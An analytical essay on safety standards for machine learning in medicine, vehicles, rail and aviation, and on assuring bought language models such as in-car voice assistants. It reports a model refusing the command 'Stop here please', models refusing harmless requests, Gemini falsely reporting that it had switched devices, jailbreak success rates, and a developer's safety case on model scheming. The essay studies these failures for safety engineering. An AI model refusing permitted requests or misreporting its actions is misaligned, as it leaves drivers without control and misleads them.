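Makers of medical devices use ISO 14971 to manage risk and IEC 62304 to develop software. IEC 62304 sorts software into classes by the worst injury it could contribute to: A for none, B for a minor injury and C for death or serious injury. Software that recommends drug doses for sepsis patients would probably be class C. The standard also has rules for "software of unknown provenance", meaning software that the manufacturer did not develop under the standard. These rules suit a machine learning library, but they don't cover the choice of patient records for training.

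In England, the National Health Service divides the system layer between the manufacturer of a product and the hospital that installs it. The manufacturer follows the clinical risk standard DCB0129, and the hospital follows DCB0160. Each keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case, with a clinician responsible for the work. The hospital starts from the manufacturer's documents.

York's 2021 analysis of the sepsis software shows why the hospital needs its own safety case. Nearly half of the causes it lists for a sudden change in dose arise when a nurse or doctor acts, and the software's developers have little control over those actions. Bad input data could be the responsibility of the hospital or the developers. McDermid and Jia put all of these causes in one system layer, and their model does not show which organisation has to act.

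The ML layer consists mostly of guidance. BS/AAMI 34971, from British and American standards bodies, helps manufacturers apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten shared principles of good practice, which include keeping training and test data independent. These principles give manufacturers aims but do not set a minimum number of patients from each group that the data should contain.

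Guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024 goes further on retraining. Before a device goes on sale, its manufacturer can describe future changes to the model and the tests each change must pass. Once the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the sepsis software, the plan might allow retraining on newer records as long as the rate of sudden dose changes stays below a fixed limit. York's 2020 model has no equivalent because McDermid and Jia left deployment out of their lifecycle.

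University of York researchers worked with NHS Digital and BSI on using AMLAS to help makers of healthcare tools meet regulatory requirements, according to the university's *New process to help tech firms develop safer AI*. They aimed to produce resources for manufacturers, not a new standard.

### How EU law gives standards weight

Standards are voluntary by default, but European law can make them hard to avoid. Under the EU's AI Act, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This applies only once the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so publication by ISO isn't enough. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Cars,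 aircraft and trains come under the Act mostly indirectly, through the laws for each sector. The Machinery Regulation, which uses the same kind of presumption, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers safety components that use machine learning.

### Did the committees adopt York's model?

Several people connect York with the vehicle standard. Simon Burton holds the university's chair of systems safety and convenes the ISO working group on AI in road vehicles (University of York, *Professor Simon Burton*). In an interview with the university, he describes himself as project lead for the PAS. He was already a visiting professor there from 2019 (Fraunhofer IKS). Hawkins sits on the British committee that follows ISO's work. He also wrote York's AMLAS guidance with others, including Jia, McDermid's co-author on the three-layer model (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance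 of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*).

McDermid and Jia published their model early enough to have influenced the PAS, whose project began the following year, on 10 September 2021, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*. But neither the dates nor the personal links establish that the committee used the model. Hawkins shows that York's method for the ML layer fits the finished PAS, but this doesn't show where the PAS came from. If any York-related work influenced the PAS, it was more likely Burton's, since the PAS includes a causal model of functional insufficiencies and he had published one in 2022.

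The University of York claims, in a submission to a national research assessment, that its software assurance principles influenced ISO 26262. The claim concerns software and mostly covers the years before the three-layer model existed.

The automotive and aviation industries probably arrived at a similar division on their own, which is a simpler explanation for the resemblance. ISO 26262 already had separate parts for systems and software, and neither dealt with training data, so a committee that wanted to keep both parts had an obvious gap to fill between them. Aviation had the same gap between ARP4754 and DO-178C, and EASA had set out the idea of learning assurance by February 2020.

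If committees with different histories separate the work in nearly the same way, the separation is unlikely to be peculiar to York, which supports McDermid and Jia's claim in one respect. But it also weakens the case for making the model the formal basis of a standard, since ISO managed without it and went further than the model on operation, tools and the division of a product into parts. The model works better as a check on a set of standards. An engineer can use it to see quickly that railway standards lack the middle layer, but would need other schemes to notice a missing rule on retraining or a hazard that only the hospital can control.

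| Sector | System layer | ML layer | Software layer | What passes between layers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (ISO) | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO 26262, with the PAS for training tools | Safety requirements down; known insufficiencies up | Each project sets its own thresholds |
| Vehicles (UL) | UL 4600 | UL 4600 | UL 4600 | Claims and evidence in one safety case | Little guidance on who does what |
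| Aircraft | ARP4754 | EASA guidance; ED-324 in draft | DO-178C | Assurance levels down; developers' added requirements up | No published ML standard yet; reinforcement learning comes later |
| Railways | EN 50126, EN 50129 | No dedicated standard | EN 50716, with a draft amendment | SILs down; conditions of use up | Training data and model verification |
| Medicine | ISO 14971, DCB0129, DCB0160 | BS/AAMI 34971 and regulators' guidance | IEC 62304 | Risk controls down; test results up; safety documents from manufacturer to hospital | No thresholds for data or performance |

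## When the model is a general-purpose one built by another company

York's sepsis team could alter and retrain its model when it found dangerous dose changes. A carmaker that wants drivers to be able to talk to their cars may not have that option, because it will often buy access to a large language model trained by a company that has never read the car's hazard analysis. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing.

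### What the buyer can no longer do

In the three-layer model, DSRs are meant to reach the people who choose the data and run the training. Here those people work for another company and finished their work before the carmaker wrote its first requirement. The carmaker can still carry out the AMLAS stages for writing requirements, testing the model and checking it in the car, but not the stages for data and learning. It can't show that the training data were relevant, complete or balanced for driving, because the developer collected them for general use. The carmaker also lacks control over much of the software layer, because the developer owns the training code and, if the model is hosted in its data centre, runs the inference program too.

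The loop between the system and ML layers also breaks. When a test fails, the carmaker can try another model or rewrite the system prompt, which contains standing instructions in ordinary language that the model might not follow. Some developers also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of the buyer's examples. However, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data had unintended consequences.

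Engineers buy parts from suppliers who don't know the final product. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes certain conditions of use, and the buyer checks that they hold. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for a flat electric motor that one of them had advised on. A car might have one at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and two at the front, or only rear motors, and the analysis had to cover every layout. The developer of a language model would have to cover cars, hospitals, warehouses and many other uses it doesn't know about.

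### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call the developer's safety work "upstream" and the application engineer's "downstream". The table applies their distinction to the car.

| | Upstream: the model's developer | Downstream: the carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | What the model could do in anyone's hands, such as help with a cyberattack | What could go wrong in this car, such as losing its headlights |
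| Controls | Training, filters on inputs and outputs, release of new versions | Choice of model, prompt, the model's authority over the car, monitors and backups |
| Evidence | Capability tests, field trials, and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave | Hazard analysis, tests in the car, service records |
| What it lacks | Knowledge of each customer's hazards | Knowledge of the training data and control over it |

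Downstream safety targets may be one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer, while model developers have reported that tens of percent of attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed. McDermid and colleagues point out that nobody can judge the second figure without knowing the context of use. For example, a driver has little reason to trick a car into clearing its windscreen, so a high success rate for attacks on the model's safeguards is almost no guide to whether the defroster will start.

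They propose two ways to connect the work. One is to extend HAZOP with "GPAI deviation classes", which would be general ways in which general-purpose AI (GPAI) models go wrong, such as distributional shift. Analysts would then interpret these classes for their own application. If a driving system moves from France to Germany, for example, the analysts would ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same have the same meaning and size. The developer's tests could supply the classes. If red teaming shows that a model often refuses harmless requests, the carmaker's analysts would add "the driver asks the car to stop and it refuses" to their list of omissions.

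The paper acknowledges that this is speculative. A conventional system has a narrow scope, so engineers can specify what it should do and identify deviations, but a general-purpose model has no comparable specification.

They also propose a modular safety case, drawing on *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). One module would cover the general-purpose model, using the developer's tests and safeguards. Others would cover the model's specific purpose, the whole system and the ethics of using it. This would make someone responsible for the missing half of the ML layer, but the paper includes only a diagram of the case, not a completed example.

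Some dangers, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a fault that disrupts every transport booking system at once, aren't specific to any one application. McDermid and colleagues would leave these to national AI regulators, who would also advise each industry's regulators.

### Language models in vehicles

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, sort the uses of language models in the car industry into four kinds:

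- support, such as voice recognition for entertainment
- risk assessment, in which a model helps engineers to analyse hazards before a car goes on sale
- real-time assistance, such as explaining why an automated car is turning
- real-time control or planning, such as converting "turn right" into instructions for the vehicle

The researchers concentrate on two problems of control. The first is value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines partly as behaviour in line with "the expected human intent of the system". AI developers treat this as a central safety question, but the researchers found that the PAS has "only a few short sections" on it. Of the five methods they take from the PAS, a buyer can carry out adversarial testing and robustness testing, adopt an ethical framework, and specify values in a system prompt. The fifth, reward modelling, is expensive and mostly available only to the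 developer. They note that system prompts remain untested as a safety measure in this kind of setting.

The second problem is latency, the delay between a request and the response, which they treat under ISO 21448. They ran Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one program transcribes the driver's speech, a language model interprets it, and a script operates the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models, ten each for motorway, junction and parking scenarios. The distances in the table are for a car at 50 km/h.

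| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance covered in the longest delay | Agreement with a keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 4.62 s | 64 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 4.55 s | 63 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 5.24 s | 73 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 s (language model alone) | 105.07 s | about 1.5 km | 19 of 30 |

Feakins and colleagues go too far in concluding that models which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer are "entirely unsuitable" for cars. They tested one such model in one configuration and abandoned their test of a second because it was so slow. A faster language model would remove only part of the delay, because transcribing the speech took between 1.19 and 1.63 seconds on average, which was most of the delay with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

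The researchers make clear that the last column doesn't measure correctness. For example, the keyword rule and all four models chose a lane change to the left for "Please speed up". The individual failures are more useful. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" with an apology and a refusal. In the Claude run, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was empty, and the model chose a lane change to the left. The carmaker could prevent the second failure with a line of ordinary code that ignores empty transcriptions.

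The researchers propose a safety argument in GSN for one hazardous event, delayed steering. One branch addresses misalignment through model choice, evaluation and guardrails, and the other addresses latency through computing hardware, model choice and continuous testing. The researchers mark parts of both branches as incomplete, partly because they don't know how a safety monitor for such a system would work. A carmaker can therefore use the argument to see which evidence it lacks for this one hazard among many, but not to justify putting a language model in control of the steering. The researchers also acknowledge that thirty commands can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

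### Two requirements for a voice assistant

An assistant that operates the lights and heating but not the steering can still be dangerous. In February 2026 a driver in China asked a Lynk & Co Z20 to turn off its reading lights. The car turned off its headlights instead, at night on a fast road, and hit a barrier, as Ismail (2026) reported in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the driver had asked the car to turn the lights back on, was told that the function was not available, and escaped unhurt. The reports don't establish that a language model was involved, but such a model could easily make the same mistake.

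Suppose a carmaker's assistant sends each request to a bought language model, which must reply with a command from a fixed list. A gateway, a short conventional program, checks the command against the state of the car before carrying it out. Hazard analysis might produce these two DSRs (the figures are invented):

- **DSR1:** While the car is moving, no spoken request shall switch off its headlights or tail lights.
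- **DSR2:** When the driver asks in ordinary words for a clear windscreen, the defroster shall start within two seconds in at least 99 percent of cases. If no valid command arrives in that time, the car shall tell the driver to use the button.

| Requirement | How to meet it | What the buyer can verify | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSR1: lights stay on | Withhold authority: the gateway rejects the command in a moving car | All of it, by testing and analysing the gateway | Nothing |
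| DSR2: the model understands the request | Language model | Performance on recordings of many drivers, with road noise | Known causes of refusal and misunderstanding |
| DSR2: it goes on understanding | Fixed version of the model | Performance after each announced change | The exact version, and notice of changes |
| DSR2: the driver gets a prompt warning | Runtime monitor with a timer | All of it, using late, empty and missing replies | Nothing |

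Carmakers have tried two kinds of remedy for the headlight problem. Huang (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet Yicai that Lynk & Co now lets drivers of moving cars switch off the headlights only by hand, while its sister brand Zeekr improved how its software interprets vague phrases such as "turn off all lights". Lynk & Co's remedy satisfies DSR1 whatever the driver says, but Zeekr's has to work for every phrase a driver might use, and no test can cover them all. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that Tesla and Xiaomi already required the car to be parked. The gateway should block only the "off" command, because a driver in the dark needs the "on" command to work.

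DSR2 is harder because it depends on the model interpreting the driver correctly. About 300 independent requests without a failure would support the 99 percent figure with 95 percent confidence, but 300 requests from ten people are not independent. None of the four models in the Talk2Drive test looks likely to pass, because even the fastest averaged 1.83 seconds and its slowest response took more than twice the time limit.

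The timer also can't detect a misunderstanding. If the model wrongly replies with a valid command to open the glovebox, the monitor will accept it. A second language model could check the first, but McDermid and colleagues warn that models trained on the same data, or adapted from the same base model, are likely to share limitations.

### What a system card can support

A system card describes a developer's tests of a model and the risks they revealed. McDermid and colleagues describe the card for OpenAI's 2024 model o1, in which the company rated the model low or medium risk for cybersecurity, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Those ratings don't help the carmaker show that the model will understand a request to clear the windscreen.

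The carmaker can use a card to identify which version the developer tested and to find behaviours to consider in its own hazard analysis, such as a tendency to refuse harmless requests. It can't use the card as evidence that either DSR is met, because the developer didn't test the car or its commands. The tests can be hard to use even for their intended purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, cites research that found evaluation reports hard to interpret because they leave out details.

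A full safety case from the developer may not transfer either. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing aims of its own. Barrett and colleagues tried to use this as a supplier's safety case and found three obstacles. The argument relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't receive with the model. Reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean harm above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The case also had unresolved defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its argument.

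RobotCorp is fictional, and the team had no real evidence for its own controls. But the first obstacle would affect any customer whose supplier tests a model together with safeguards that it does not supply with the model.

### Updates that nobody announces

A company that retrains its own detector knows when to repeat its tests, but a carmaker using a language model that runs in the developer's data centre may not, because the model can change overnight without the carmaker's knowledge. In September 2026 some drivers found that Google's Gemini assistant had started refusing to control their smart-home devices from the car, although the same commands had worked before. Horne (2026), in *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*, could not establish the cause, which may not have been the model. A carmaker in that position would have had the same difficulty,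 and would have had to treat its DSR2 test results as doubtful until it found the cause.

Horne also describes an earlier fault on smartwatches, in which Gemini reported that it had switched devices when nothing had happened. A car should therefore check the defroster itself before confirming that it is on, rather than repeat the model's reply.

The carmaker can look for unannounced changes to the model by sending the same recorded requests every day and comparing the answers. This will catch a change that affects many requests but will probably miss one that affects very few. If an update breaks one request in 500, a random set of 300 recordings has a 55 percent chance of containing no example, and sending the same set again the next day won't help. Running a fixed copy of the model in the car is a stronger defence because the model then changes only when the carmaker installs a new one,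 but the carmaker would still lack the evidence about its training.

Carmakers should also review announced updates, because these often give the assistant control of more functions. In May 2026, Kumari reported in *Cars with Google built-in get Gemini for natural interactions, car control* that Gemini would replace an older assistant in existing cars and could adjust the defroster. According to TechRadar's Danish edition, Tesla's assistant, Grok, could not operate any part of the car when it arrived in 2025, but by summer 2026 it could control the heating and open the glovebox. The Chinese outlet IT Home reported that Tesla's head of AI said in July that the company was working on spoken control of its driving system. The carmaker should revisit its hazard analysis for each new function, even if the model is unchanged.

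### Putting the evidence in the contract

Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply conditions of safe use, an analysis of failures, and test data tied to an identified configuration, as makers of other safety-related parts already do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that reviewers need to know which changes would invalidate the developer's argument. For the voice assistant, a contract could turn these ideas into specific duties.

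| Contract term | What it would do for the carmaker |
|---|---|
| The developer names the exact version and keeps it available for an agreed period | Test results for DSR2 remain valid |
| The developer gives notice before changing the model, its filters or its built-in instructions | The carmaker can repeat its tests before drivers meet the change |
| The developer lists known failures and the languages and conditions it tested | Analysts can add them to the HAZOP |
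| The developer reports relevant failures found by other customers | The carmaker can act before the same failure occurs in its cars |
| An independent assessor may inspect confidential results | The safety case can cite evidence that the developer won't publish |

European law offers some support for such terms. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains that, under Article 25 of the AI Act, a developer should make clear whether its model suits a high-risk use and under what conditions. The same article provides for voluntary model terms, and other bodies, including a group concerned with public procurement and the Society for Computers & Law, have already drafted sample clauses. The Act applies to cars mostly indirectly, so a carmaker would have to adapt these clauses.

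A developer with millions of customers may refuse to promise notice of model changes, and one that signs a contract may still breach it. If the developer changes the model without notice, only the gateway keeps the headlights on at the time, although the carmaker may win damages later.

### Inside or outside the safety function

Ismail argues that carmakers should keep anything critical to safe driving away from voice control. Similarly, Huang reports that a draft Chinese standard would require physical controls for 19 functions, including lights and demisting. There is also a theoretical case for keeping language models out of safety-critical functions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that generative AI has none of these. A bought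 language model probably belongs in class III of TR 5469, for which nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

Engineers have to check the wiring and code to verify that a general-purpose model is outside the safety function. An assistant meant only to adjust the cabin lighting can still affect the headlights if someone connects them to the same software.

Others think engineers can assure a language model whose role is limited. McDermid and colleagues maintain that downstream methods still apply to general-purpose models if the methods are adapted. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG Argument to models whose internals the buyer can't inspect. In the RobotCorp trial, the team could not justify general use of the model, but the case began to look feasible once they restricted the model to writing code and added controls around it. Even then, they scaled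 the decision back from deploying the agent to investing in further controls and evidence.

The two sides hardly disagree about DSR1, because the carmaker can assure it with a conventional gateway and needs no confidence in the model. They disagree about requirements like DSR2, where safety depends on the model understanding what someone meant. Neither the Talk2Drive results nor any developer's evidence so far supports relying on a language model there. The carmaker should put the safety requirement on the defrost button and offer the voice command as a convenience. It should also let the assistant turn the defroster on but not off, so that a misunderstanding can't switch off a defroster the driver has turned on by hand.
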